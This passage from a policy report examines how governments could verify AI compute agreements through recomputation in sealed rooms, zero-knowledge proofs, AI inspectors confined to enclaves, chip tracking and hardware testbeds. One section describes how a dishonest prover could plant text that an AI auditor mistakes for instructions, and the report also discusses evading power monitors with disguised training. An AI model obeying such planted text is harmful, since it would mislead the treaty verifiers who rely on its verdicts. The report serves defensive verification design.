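The room might need only three server racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre. But security would have to be stricter, because the verifier's equipment would be handling the prover's secrets and a leak of a few bits could matter. Cankaya leaves open how to install the equipment and supply it with power securely. The information barriers that arms control laboratories built for warheads had a similar purpose, but none of them had to run a large AI model.

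Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make the room unnecessary. The prover would supply a mathematical proof that the declared model produced the declared output, and the verifier's equipment would never touch the data. These proofs take a lot of computing, but proving only a random sample of the work makes that less of an obstacle. One system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, so 300 such proofs would occupy that chip for about 67 hours. Even a proof that took a hundred times as much computing as the original work would add only 1% to the total if the prover used it on one segment in 10,000. However, frontier models are much larger than the one zkLLM was used on, and standard proof systems reveal the model's architecture. They also calculate in whole numbers, and nobody has yet worked out how to reproduce a chip's exact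 rounding inside a proof with a reasonable amount of computing.

### AI inspectors that give one answer

Recomputation can confirm that a model produced a document, but it can't show whether the document breaks a rule. A human inspector could read the document and decide whether it does, but would leave knowing the prover's secrets. An AI inspector could read the same material, give its verdict and then be deleted.

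Rowstron (2026) built a prototype at ARIA, described in *Agentic Witnessing*. The prover first commits to a fixed set of files by hashing them. An AI auditor then starts inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip like those used in confidential computing. The verifier sends a question, the auditor searches the files, and a filter blocks any reply except "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The auditor keeps no memory after the session, and both sides receive a signed record that ties the answers to the files.

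Each reply is one of four options and carries at most two bits of information, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. Stealing a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about a hundred billion sessions. A 256-bit encryption key could in principle leak in four sessions, so the limit has to apply across sessions, and provers should keep such keys out of the files.

Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, asking whether each program had five properties that its paper described. As a control, he gave it code from the wrong paper, and it could distinguish this from the correct code. This was a fairly easy test, because none of the programmers had been trying to mislead an AI.

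A dishonest prover would try to mislead the auditor, and could do so by placing text in the files that the auditor mistakes for instructions. Rowstron does not claim to prevent this. The system instead keeps a permanent record of what the auditor read, so an investigator could find the deception later. That may deter a company that could be taken to court, but a government would be harder to punish.

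When the two sides are rivals, the enclave is another weakness, because both must trust the chip it runs on. Cankaya would instead run the inspection software in the sealed room, on each side's own computers. The prototype can also send material to a more capable model run by an outside company. This keeps the files hidden from the verifier but exposes some of them to that company. For a treaty, the inspector would have to be a model that both governments can run and examine themselves.

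### Looking for chips nobody declared

None of these methods can check a building that the verifier does not know about. Satellites can find the largest sites, but smaller ones are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI told 404 Media that many data centres under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of AI computing. It also warned that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses the chips inside.

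Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips more than buildings. Few factories make advanced AI chips, and each chip's sales leave records. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that none were removed. Future chips could also prove roughly where they are. Servers in known places would send a message to the chip and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could reply from elsewhere, so this method too depends on secure hardware.

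Searching records will not find every chip. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that two cooperating governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips through large data centres and the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. If there were ten million chips, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000. The estimate also applies to governments that want to find the chips, and a government that planned to cheat would have reason to get rid of some of the records.

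Chip tracking also needs a definition of an AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce agreements, covers specialised AI chips but leaves open whether ordinary processors or consumer graphics cards could also be used to break an agreement. It considers only technical feasibility, not the legal and commercial objections that a real inspection system would face.

Whistleblowers can reveal what records miss. If 500 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. The real chance could be far lower, because a government would choose loyal people, watch them closely and tell as few as possible, and their decisions would not be independent. Automation may reduce it further, because a project run mostly by AI systems would involve fewer people who could report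 it.

Interviews have a similar weakness, since accomplices may be able to lie convincingly. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help but warn that governments could abuse it. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the prover's permission, but they often cannot show it without revealing how they obtained it. These layers are most valuable for giving technical inspectors a reason to visit a particular building and check what is there.

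### Ready now or in a few years

The Oxford Martin and MIRI reports seem to disagree about how soon compute verification could support an agreement. Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. Scher and Thiergart also thought that most technical methods needed years of research, but they judged that verifying many agreements was probably feasible even if governments needed it very soon, because physical inspections could often replace missing technology. According to a later MIRI proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a system based on tracking chips and checking their use would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today.

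Much of the difference comes from how much the prover has to reveal. The Oxford Martin paper deliberately makes the problem hard by assuming that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that a treaty might cover military and intelligence work whose secrets the checks must protect. MIRI's 2025 proposal assumes that governments are frightened enough to accept intrusive inspections. It also limits the scale of training, which is easier to check than detailed rules about what each model may do.

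AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues, much as MIRI does, that inspectors who worked beside laboratory staff, questioned them and examined the hardware could make unapproved training extremely hard to hide. This is plausible when a government inspects its own companies, but less convincing when the government itself is cheating, because it could control which buildings foreign inspectors visit and what the staff dare to tell them.

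The 2026 experiments give some support to both institutes. Exact recomputation removes an obstacle that had seemed fundamental, and Cankaya's sealed room may avoid the need for the trusted data centre that MIRI had doubted anyone could build. But power readings were weak on their own, and nobody has yet tested a complete system against a capable attacker. Two governments that wanted an agreement next year would probably have to choose a simple limit on training and let foreign inspectors see more than either would like.

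## Ranking the problems and dividing them among countries

Barely 50 people work in the field worldwide, so a lead institution cannot pursue every method at once. It should start from the promises governments might want to make, because even an excellent tool is of little use if it checks a claim nobody plans to negotiate.

### From agreements to claims

Officials can draw the list of possible agreements from existing work. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight detailed proposals and finds that many policies recur across them. Harack and colleagues sort agreements into five families and judge whether governments could verify one example from each (two for regulation).

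| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing what one state knows about AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources | A joint international project | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting a dangerous computation and responding | No | Maybe |
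| Regulate | Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Research would make the most difference to verifying rules on data-centre computing. Members of a joint project can usually see how it spends their money and chips, so they need few new tools. Weapons rules would still be hard to verify after five years, mainly for political reasons.

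The institution then has to turn each agreement into claims that specify an amount, a deadline and a tolerable error. "No dangerous training" is too vague to check. A checkable claim might be that no site will use more than 10^25 operations on a training run after January 2029. The verifier might want a 90% chance of discovering a violation within 60 days. Baker and colleagues warn that this translation is itself an unsolved problem, because a limit on operations may not prevent the harmful capability that worried the negotiators.

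Some claims should be dropped at this stage. The Institute for Progress suggests several rules for mock agreements, including a ban on using models for research that makes viruses more dangerous. It also mentions a rule allowing reinforcement learning only when the aim is to make models safer, but concedes that this rule may be impossible to verify even in principle.

For each remaining claim, the institution lists a method of detecting each way of cheating. A cheat will choose the easiest way. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, raising the 90% to 99% would achieve very little, because a sensible cheat would build a hidden data centre.

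### Scoring the research problems

Suppose a government settles on five claims about a data centre:

- It does only inference.
- It runs only models that have passed agreed tests.
- It has not hosted a large training run.
- Its developers kept agreed biological data out of training.
- Nobody uses its models for a banned purpose.

A simple score for each research problem is:

score = claims served × chance of a working tool by the deadline × share of the work nobody has started

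The middle term combines how long the work will take with how likely it is to succeed. The inputs below are rough guesses, meant to show how the method works.

| Research problem | Claims served | Chance by end of 2028 | Chance by end of 2032 | Share not started | Score, 2028 | Score, 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed room for checking evidence | 5 | 30% | 70% | 90% | 1.35 | 3.15 |
| Limits on network speed | 2 | 70% | 40% | 90% | 1.26 | 0.72 |
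| Network taps | 5 | 40% | 70% | 60% | 1.20 | 2.10 |
| Tamper-resistant power meters | 2 | 60% | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| AI inspectors | 2 | 30% | 60% | 80% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| New chips with stronger security | 5 | 5% | 50% | 60% | 0.15 | 1.50 |

The ranking depends heavily on the deadline. New chips rank last for 2028 but third for 2032. Limits on network speed fall from second to fifth, because developers are getting better at training over slow connections. The top three scores for 2028 are too close for their order to mean much. If the sealed room had a 25% chance instead of 30%, it would drop to third.

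Multiplying also ensures that a tool with no chance of working scores zero, however many claims it would serve. But the formula treats the problems as independent, and some depend on others. A network tap, for example, is of little use without a sealed room for checking its evidence. Before spending money, the institution should make sure that its top choices together form a complete method for at least one claim. Speed limits, chip counts and cameras could do that for the inference claim.

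Baker and colleagues filter their own list of open problems in a similar way. They keep problems that are hard, have received little work relative to their difficulty, and could play a major part in verification. They also exclude technology that governments could easily abuse, such as better lie detection. A lead institution should adopt that last test as a veto, because a high score does not justify building a tool that governments could use to interrogate dissidents.

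Slow projects need separate treatment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as counters built into chips, are the least mature. A government that always funds whatever looks most promising over the next two years would never start work on them. Scher and Thiergart list work that has to begin early, including trusted computing facilities, records of where existing chips are, and chips that can run models but not train them. They also include protecting model weights from theft, because once a model has been stolen, nobody can monitor all its copies. Reserving a fixed share of the budget for such work would keep it funded even if it ranked low.

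Cankaya would object to choosing claims first. His proposed system records evidence of every job, so governments could decide later which rules to check and could search old records with better software. He also expects totals, such as the share of computing spent on training, will not be enough to stop covert development. Amodo, by contrast, wants governments to name their priorities but would like many teams to design systems around different claims. A general system would be more valuable if it worked, but it depends on several unfinished parts. The sensible course is to make the general system the main project and also develop one crude method that could be ready sooner.

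### How long the work takes

Scher and Thiergart give the fullest set of published estimates, which cover both designing a tool and putting it into use. The last column is based on work starting in January 2027.

| Tool | Estimate | Ready |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Under 1 year | During 2027 |
| Limits on network speed | Under 2 years | By the end of 2028 |
| Sensors for chip activity | 1–3 years | End of 2027 to end of 2029 |
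| Secure processor added to existing chips | 1–3 years | End of 2027 to end of 2029 |
| Re-running samples of work | 1–5 years | End of 2027 to end of 2031 |
| Data centre that both sides trust | 1–6 years | End of 2027 to end of 2032 |
| New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years | End of 2028 to end of 2031 |

These figures are very rough. Scher and Thiergart call them quick, preliminary estimates and have low confidence in most of them. They give one to three years in one passage and two to five years in another for much the same secure processor. They made the estimates in November 2024, so teams may have done some of the work since then.

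The estimates also assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart rate a tool's feasibility as "medium" if fewer than 200 experts could probably make the necessary advances in a year. At that limit, the work would occupy all 50 people in the field for four years, or the 15 full-time engineers Milton counted for more than 13 years. Adding people does not shorten a project proportionally, but a government that keeps the field at its present size should expect much later dates than those in the table.

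The estimated time for new chips depends heavily on the assumptions. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to five years includes the time for the new chips to replace most of the old ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and then another four years before enough chips are in use. On that estimate, work that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

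### A device wanted by the end of 2028

Baker and colleagues recommend that researchers develop and pilot a tool, then have world-class specialists attack it, and only then ask companies to manufacture and adopt it. Intelligence agencies and chip makers have little time to spare, so it makes sense to involve them only once there is a tool worth attacking or manufacturing.

Suppose a government wants a device installed by the end of 2028. If development takes 12 months, red-teaming takes nine, and manufacture and installation take another 12, the work takes 33 months in total and had to begin by the end of March 2026. A team that started in January 2027 would finish at the end of September 2029.

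Overlapping the stages could recover the lost nine months:

| Stage | One after another | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| Development | January to December 2027 | January to December 2027 |
| Red-teaming | January to September 2028 | July 2027 to March 2028 |
| Manufacture and installation | October 2028 to September 2029 | January to December 2028 |

The attackers would begin by testing designs and unfinished parts. Cankaya published his system as a draft, hoping critics would find its faults before anyone built it.

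The risk is that the attackers find a serious flaw after production has begun. Suppose they find one in March 2028 and engineers need three months to fix it. Production would restart in July and finish in June 2029, six months late. The same repair would delay the one-after-another schedule to December 2029. Overlapping is therefore faster even in this case, but the government might have to scrap three months' output, or about a quarter of the devices. That is probably acceptable for a cheap power meter, but it would be much harder to accept if each device had to go inside a sealed case with an expensive AI chip.

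Published estimates can replace some of these illustrative figures. Scher and Thiergart put the number of advanced AI chips in the world in the low millions, and think that producing sensors for all of them could take many months or a couple of years. Twelve months for manufacture and installation is reasonable but could be too short. Devices on the cables leaving a building would be quicker to supply than a sensor for every chip, because fewer are needed. The nine months for red-teaming are still a guess.

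A cruder tool can also save time, though it may expose more secrets. In one of Scher and Thiergart's suggestions, inspectors briefly see a data centre's code and record the power use and network traffic of each permitted job. After they leave, a program compares later readings with those records. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in under two years, so a team that started in January 2027 could meet the deadline without overlapping any stages. However, the inspectors might have to live on site, with little contact with home, until the secrets they had seen were out of date.

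Even a device ready by the end of 2028 may come too late. The Institute for Progress notes that OpenAI aims to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, nine months earlier.

Governments also cannot assume that an early pause would hold until better tools arrive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which each country's computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time others have to respond. Both sides have reason to cooperate only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from the agreement. In one of the paper's examples, that condition holds only through month 18.9. A device that took 33 months to develop, starting on the first day of the pause, would arrive about 14 months too late. The result depends on the model's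 assumptions, but it suggests that research should begin well before an agreement does, and that tools which detect cheating quickly deserve extra weight.

### What each country can contribute

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes two ways to use hardware for verification: controlling where it goes and changing how it is designed. No country can do both alone, because the supply chain for AI chips crosses several borders. A natural division would give each country the problems its own companies and specialists understand best.

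| Country | What it has | Work it could lead |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designers and leading AI companies | Getting reliable data from chips, and supplying realistic workloads for tests |
| United Kingdom | Government security specialists | Attacking other countries' prototypes |
| Netherlands | The maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines | Tracking machines that could equip a secret factory |
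| Taiwan | The factories that make most advanced AI chips | Counting chips and comparing samples with approved designs |
| South Korea | Leading makers of fast memory | Checking that a server's memory holds nothing undeclared |
| Thailand and other hosts | Data centres that foreign developers rent | Working out who is responsible when a customer breaks a rule |

American companies have the strongest claim to the work on chips. Nvidia's H100 already counts the operations it performs and the data it moves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers these counters the cheapest starting point for metering but the weakest against a determined cheat, because Nvidia built them to find software faults and the chip's operator can reach them through the firmware. They may be good enough for domestic rules that cloud companies are willing to follow. Strengthening them for a treaty would require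 Nvidia's help.

British specialists should not be the only people who attack Amodo's devices, because Amodo is a British company. An American or Japanese team could also attack them, while Britain tests American designs.

The Netherlands and Taiwan can help find hidden chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and inspectors could use a record of where those machines are to estimate the most chips a secret factory could produce. In Taiwan, inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and check a random sample against the agreed design. Beijing would probably object to treating Taiwan as a separate party, so the chipmaker TSMC might have to supply the data as a company.

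Export controls could make these governments' help less useful. The Institute for Progress wants the United States both to press its allies to stop selling more kinds of chip-making equipment to China and to prepare verification measures with the Chinese government. The same sales records would serve both purposes, so China may suspect that a verification register is a way to enforce the controls. The allies would also need rules about who can use the data and for what.

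Data centres in other countries need attention early. According to the Institute for Progress, both American and Chinese developers use large amounts of computing power abroad, and the White House says that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. If a customer there broke an agreement, the customer, the cloud company or either government might be at fault. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, so that a failure to report would be evidence of complicity. A host country could test this with volunteers before any treaty existed.

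This division doesn't cover Huawei's chips, which no allied country designs. Tools that worked only on Nvidia's products would check American compliance with a US-China agreement far better than Chinese compliance, so Chinese engineers would have to do some of the work.

Countries could agree through their AI institutes on who works on which problem, but the parts they build must also work together. If they all build tools to verify the same one or two claims, they will find out sooner whether, for example, a Korean memory check works on an American server with a British network tap.

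### Work to do twice

Dividing the work among countries reduces the need for scarce researchers, but governments will have to duplicate some of it because they will not trust a rival's results. Each side would trust only its own computers in Cankaya's sealed room, so each government would have to supply its own, write its own software to re-run the samples and employ its own red team.

Computer scientists have used similar methods against ordinary hackers. Cankaya cites N-Variant Systems, which runs different versions of a program side by side and withholds the output until they agree, so an attacker has to fool all of them with the same input. Another project, SAFER PATH, spreads work across many untrusted processors. Its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip, so it could show that the method ran, but not how much protection different suppliers would add.

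Suppose two teams build checking devices, and each device has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that a particular attack could exploit. If the flaws are independent, the attack defeats both devices 1% of the time. If both teams use the same chip and the flaw is in the chip, it defeats both 10% of the time. When two allied laboratories buy identical servers, the second purchase therefore repeats much of the cost of the first but adds little protection.

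Other work needs doing only once. Both sides can inspect an optical splitter, so they can share a design. They can also share file formats and measurements of how much power ordinary training uses, provided each side can repeat a few of the measurements.

Duplication conflicts with the need for speed. Cankaya wants a system that engineers can fit to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the monitored hardware. He also says it takes years to secure a complex processor's supply chain well enough for even one government. Most countries could not make such a processor domestically. The duplicated parts should therefore be as simple as possible, and only the main rivals need a complete set. Britain, for example, might accept results from American equipment, which China could not do.

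### Better evidence can reveal more secrets

Mark Daley argues in War on the Rocks that progress on one part of the verification problem can make another part worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size. To check compliance, a monitor might ask about chip numbers, connections, utilisation and network traffic. The answers could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Hiding these details leaves doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access.

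Suppose a data centre sends the verifier one bit every hour, showing whether a declared training run is in progress. At 8,760 bits a year, stealing a one-terabyte model this way would take about 900 million years. But the reports would show when each run began and ended, which could reveal a developer's timetable. Monthly reports would hide most of that, but a violation could then go unnoticed for a month. Better cryptography can't remove this trade-off, because the verifier is entitled to see the same reports that could reveal the timetable.

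Daley adds that a rival could later learn more from stored reports by combining them with satellite images, job advertisements and purchase records. Cankaya's design partly avoids this by sending the verifier only fingerprints of the detailed records. But the prover would have to store sensitive data for years and accept that inspectors might later search it with software that nobody has written yet.

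Daley's warning applies more strongly to tools that collect a new kind of information than to tools that only process existing information more safely. Exact re-running and AI inspectors, for example, could improve the evidence while letting fewer secrets out, and Daley accepts that new technology can let states verify more while intruding less. A lead institution could give extra weight to tools that only process existing information more safely, since they are easier for both sides to accept.

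Some choices would still be political. One project might raise the chance of catching a violation from 80% to 90% but reveal how busy each site is, while another might leave the chance at 80% and reveal much less. Engineers can estimate these figures, but, as the argument over inspections in 1963 showed, they cannot determine whether a government should fear cheating more than spying. Cankaya asks his readers how much covert work would be enough to matter, and his designs depend on the answer. Before researchers rank their projects, ministers should therefore decide how large a violation they could accept missing and which facts about their own data centres must stay secret.

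They should also decide early whether military computing is covered. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres inside sensitive military sites, because that makes inspection much harder. Keeping the two apart requires no new technology and would reduce what a foreign inspector could learn by accident. But if an agreement exempted military sites altogether, a government could move its forbidden work there.

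## Funding the research, supplying hardware and testing the results

A lead institution's research problems need different kinds of funding. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their network gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts, so one grant could pay for it. A sealed room that two rival governments trust would need several specialist teams to build parts that fit together, and someone to manage those teams.

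### Matching the money to the problem

| Way of paying | Problems it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Small devices and early research, such as network taps and AI inspectors | Separate teams may build parts that do not fit together |
| Research-agency programme | Whole systems, such as the sealed room | Takes time to set up and depends on a good manager |
| Prizes | Problems with a result anyone can score, such as faster proofs | Shuts out teams that cannot pay their own costs |
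| Hardware from companies | Testbeds | Donors may object to tampering |
| Philanthropy | Work that has to start before a budget arrives | Donors cannot commit a government |

Donors and research groups already offer some small grants. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting on verification, lists an incubator that the funder Coefficient Giving runs for people who might start new organisations, and quick research grants from the meeting's organisers. It also lists a call for proposals from the Institute for Progress, which pays $10,000 for a winning idea and helps to find money and a team to carry it out. More than 100 researchers and engineers came to the meeting, about twice as many as the Institute counts in the whole field, so small grants could probably draw in specialists from neighbouring subjects. But applications for the research grants and the incubator closed in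 June. A lead institution could offer grants at regular intervals, so that engineers could plan a move from another job.

An agency such as DARPA would suit the larger systems. Its programme manager could hire one contractor to build the taps and another to build the sealed room, give both the same specification, and replace either if the work went badly. The Institute for Progress suggests that DARPA or the National Science Foundation could support products that are nearly ready to sell through Small Business Innovation Research grants, a federal scheme for young companies.

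Prizes work best when the goal is clear but nobody knows which team or method will reach it. The Institute proposes starting with two topics: faster zero-knowledge proofs, and ways to recognise a workload from readings such as a chip's power draw. The ZPrize competitions produced average speedups of 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the category, and one of 150 times. If a contest made FlashProve 11.3 times faster, its overhead would fall from 72 times to about six times. That would still be too slow to check every answer but might be tolerable for a small sample.

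The second topic needs careful rules. According to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, an earlier classifier that used readings from the chip itself was 98% accurate in general but caught only 43% of the training hidden by one kind of disguise. A prize for the best average score would reward that classifier. The Institute wants the money to go to methods that resist tampering, so entrants should face disguises they have not seen before.

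DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge shows how to score such a contest. The organisers planted flaws in 54 million lines of code, so they knew what a perfect result would be. CyberScoop reports that the AI systems of the seven finalists, chosen from 90 teams, found 77% of the planted flaws and repaired 61%, and that the winner received $4 million. The systems also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws. Organisers of a verification prize could plant hidden training jobs among ordinary ones in the same way.

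A 2010 law already lets American agencies run prize contests, accept private money for the prizes and have a non-profit administer the contests. The law bars agencies from giving donors special consideration in return, which would matter if AI companies funded a contest whose winning tool might later be used to inspect them.

Companies could contribute equipment as well as money. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reports that in October 2026 eleven companies pledged AI tools and computing to the US government's science programme, including $1 billion from Nvidia. One per cent of the $2.4 billion total would be $24 million, about the price of a good cluster for building prototypes.

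Much of that help comes as cloud computing credits, which are of limited use here because verification engineers need to open servers, cut into cables, attach probes and sometimes ruin a machine. No cloud company would allow this on equipment that other customers were using. The lead institution should therefore ask for machines instead, with written permission to alter or destroy them and no right for the donor to block publication. It should also ask for recent models, because companies will be tempted to give away chips they no longer need.

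### What the hardware costs

The Institute for Progress calls access to advanced hardware a major bottleneck. It gives rough prices for three sizes of testbed. It also cites RAND's estimates for a secure data centre, which look like a natural comparison.

| Equipment | Cost | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| One advanced AI server | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Testing power meters, signed reports from chips and re-runs of small jobs |
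| One rack-scale system | Over $3 million | Testing taps on the links between many chips, and wiping a rack's memory |
| A good prototyping cluster | Perhaps tens of millions of dollars | Testing several tools at once on training spread over many machines |
| RAND's secure data centre, trial version | $37–50 million | Running finished models while protecting them from theft |
| RAND's secure data centre, full version | $277–345 million | The same for a large organisation |

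RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings that would protect trained models from the most capable foreign intelligence services, using strict internal partitions and links that carry data in only one direction. RAND assumes the operator is trustworthy and the thieves are outsiders, whereas a treaty verifier has to suspect the operator. RAND also accepts limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who can enter, but a verification testbed needs engineers who change the software every day and visitors who attach their own devices.

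Security and verification can conflict even in a finished building. The Institute warns that some verification equipment gives thieves more points to attack. It therefore recommends separate clusters for the two, with as much verification in the secure cluster as its security allows. RAND thinks engineers could build its design now with proven technology, while most verification tools are still prototypes. RAND's figures therefore give a rough idea of what an unusual data centre costs, but they are not an estimate for a verifiable one.

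### Using public computers

Britain is already paying for a hardware testbed that might save a verification team some money. ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab* describes a laboratory run by CommonAI, a community interest company, with £50 million from ARIA and £20 million from the government. Each rack tests one unproven technology, such as a new processor or way of connecting chips, and real users run AI models on it so that engineers can compare the whole system with commercial products.

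The laboratory could probably host a narrow experiment. Its engineers are used to fitting other people's devices into working racks, and their comparisons would show how much a network tap slows a system. One of the first four racks tests very fast optical switches, which are relevant to tapping optical links. ARIA is inviting outside organisations to propose future racks.

It would make a poor main testbed. Partners must match the laboratory's contribution with money or technical work, which could exclude a small non-profit. The racks use novel inference hardware, while most frontier developers train on more conventional systems. A start-up trying to impress customers will also not want a red team to break its demonstration.

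The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) lists larger public machines, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, Dawn and Zenith in Cambridge, and the supercomputing centre in Edinburgh. Milton suggests using Isambard and the data centres in Britain's AI Growth Zones for experiments. A shared supercomputer is a good place to record what ordinary work looks like on thousands of chips, provided its users agree, but not to tamper with hardware, because a mistake could stop hundreds of unrelated research projects. The Growth Zones depend largely on private investment, so any experiment there would need a company's consent.

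The plan's £750 million supercomputer, which has not been built yet, may offer more. It will combine several types of chip, with a £150 million order for new inference chips followed by £250 million for other specialised hardware. Fitting power meters and leaving room for network taps is much cheaper before construction than afterwards, so AISI could ask for both while the government is still buying the parts.

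AISI also belongs to a research programme that overlaps with verification. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) describes joint work with the NCSC and the science department on protecting AI models. Possible topics include proving that a machine is running exactly the approved weights and making confidential computing easier to trust, and the partners plan technical pilots in a controlled setting. The programme mainly aims to protect honest operators from theft, and its January notice requested information but offered no funding. Still, a verification team could share the programme's staff and some of its equipment. The hardware plan's separate £18 million programme for hardware security might help pay for small, secure processors.

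### A first year on £10 million

Suppose AISI received the £10 million that Milton recommends. The salaries and grant sizes below are illustrative, and the hardware prices follow the Institute's ranges.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 15 people at £180,000 each, including overheads | £2.7 million |
| Hardware | One rack at £2.3 million, two servers at £0.3 million each, £0.4 million for meters, taps and electricity, and £0.4 million for replacing what testers break | £3.7 million |
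| Grants | Five at £400,000 each | £2.0 million |
| Red-teaming | Eight outside specialists at £200,000 each | £1.6 million |
| **Total** | | **£10.0 million** |

Fifteen is as many full-time engineers as Milton counts in the whole world, so AISI would have to train most of its recruits. If they joined halfway through the year on average, they would cost only £1.35 million that year. The institute should be able to carry the unspent money into the next year so that it doesn't have to spend it in a hurry or lose it.

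A donated rack would save £2.3 million, enough to pay almost 13 more people for a year and nearly double the team, if AISI could find people to hire. In the second year the institute would already own its hardware, so it could spend more on grants and attacks.

The budget could not pay for a good prototyping cluster. Even a $20 million cluster (about £15 million) would exceed it, and RAND's trial facility would cost £28–37 million. The NCSC would have to lend its own people, because £1.6 million would not pay for attackers as capable as a foreign intelligence service. A year's work on one rack would not show whether the same tools could work on 100,000 chips.

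### Amodo's pilot in Sheffield

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot compares the original and recomputed outputs using DiFR, a method that allows for rounding differences. The immediate aim is to check inference, for example by showing that a data centre is running the model it declared. Amodo is also working on power analysis and memory wipes.

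The most detailed result from Amodo's hardware comes from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, for which Tom Kimpson clamped a current probe to one H200 that Amodo hosts and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. His monitor learned only the pattern of permitted work and raised an alarm when the current departed from it, whereas most earlier detectors learned from examples of forbidden training. A verifier using his monitor therefore does not have to guess in advance how an operator might disguise training.

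The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds. All the episodes used the same general kind of disguise, and nobody adjusted it in response to the monitor, so they were not a random sample of everything a cheat might do. If they had been, the result would have suggested with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1.6% of attempts. The model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters.

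The monitor's results depend on the recordings of permitted work. With one faulty set, the same monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Running a known training job as a test exposed that fault, but not every fault that Kimpson tried. A verifier would therefore have to supervise the recordings closely.

False alarms are another obstacle to monitoring a large site. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 16 chips monitored separately would produce about 44 false alarms a day, and 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000. A rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain, but even a rate 100 times lower would produce about 2,700 a day across 100,000 chips. Inspectors would need to combine signals from many chips, or use each alarm only to decide which work to re-run.

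Amodo's first attempt to wipe a rack's memory in a way that a verifier could check reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. This was much worse than Cankaya had estimated. A lead institution should know about such gaps between estimates and test results before it designs an inspection that relies on a quick wipe.

### Lucid's two servers and its outside red team

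Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project inside a government-funded research institute that runs its own computing clusters. Lucid is adding verification equipment to two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, while the servers do the institute's real work. The equipment has to support claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded.

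The operator first signs a list of the jobs it intends to run. A control module starts before the rest of the server, checks that nobody has altered the basic software, and signs the power readings. The processors report which model is loaded, and a special network card measures traffic without keeping its contents. Another computer inside the cluster compares this evidence with the list of jobs and issues a signed receipt. Each receipt is linked to the one before it, so a later change to the record would be detectable.

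Lucid gives some targets by which others can judge the project:

- The estimate of computing from power readings should be within 10% of H100 benchmarks.
- The system should notice if anyone moves the chips without permission.
- It should notice network traffic above an agreed level.
- Lucid should fix every vulnerability found in testing that rates as "high" or "critical".

A 10% error is small on 16 chips, where it equals the work of fewer than two. At a site with 100,000 chips, it would equal the work of 10,000, so a treaty would need a better estimate or other evidence to reduce the error. The last target gives Lucid a reason to argue that a flaw is only "medium", so the red team should decide how serious each flaw is.

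Lucid builds and repairs the system, while the host institute controls the attacks. The institute writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid beforehand. Before testing starts, the two agree on how they will publish the results, including failures. The attacks will cover the servers' basic software, reports about the running model, power readings, network traffic and the physical equipment.

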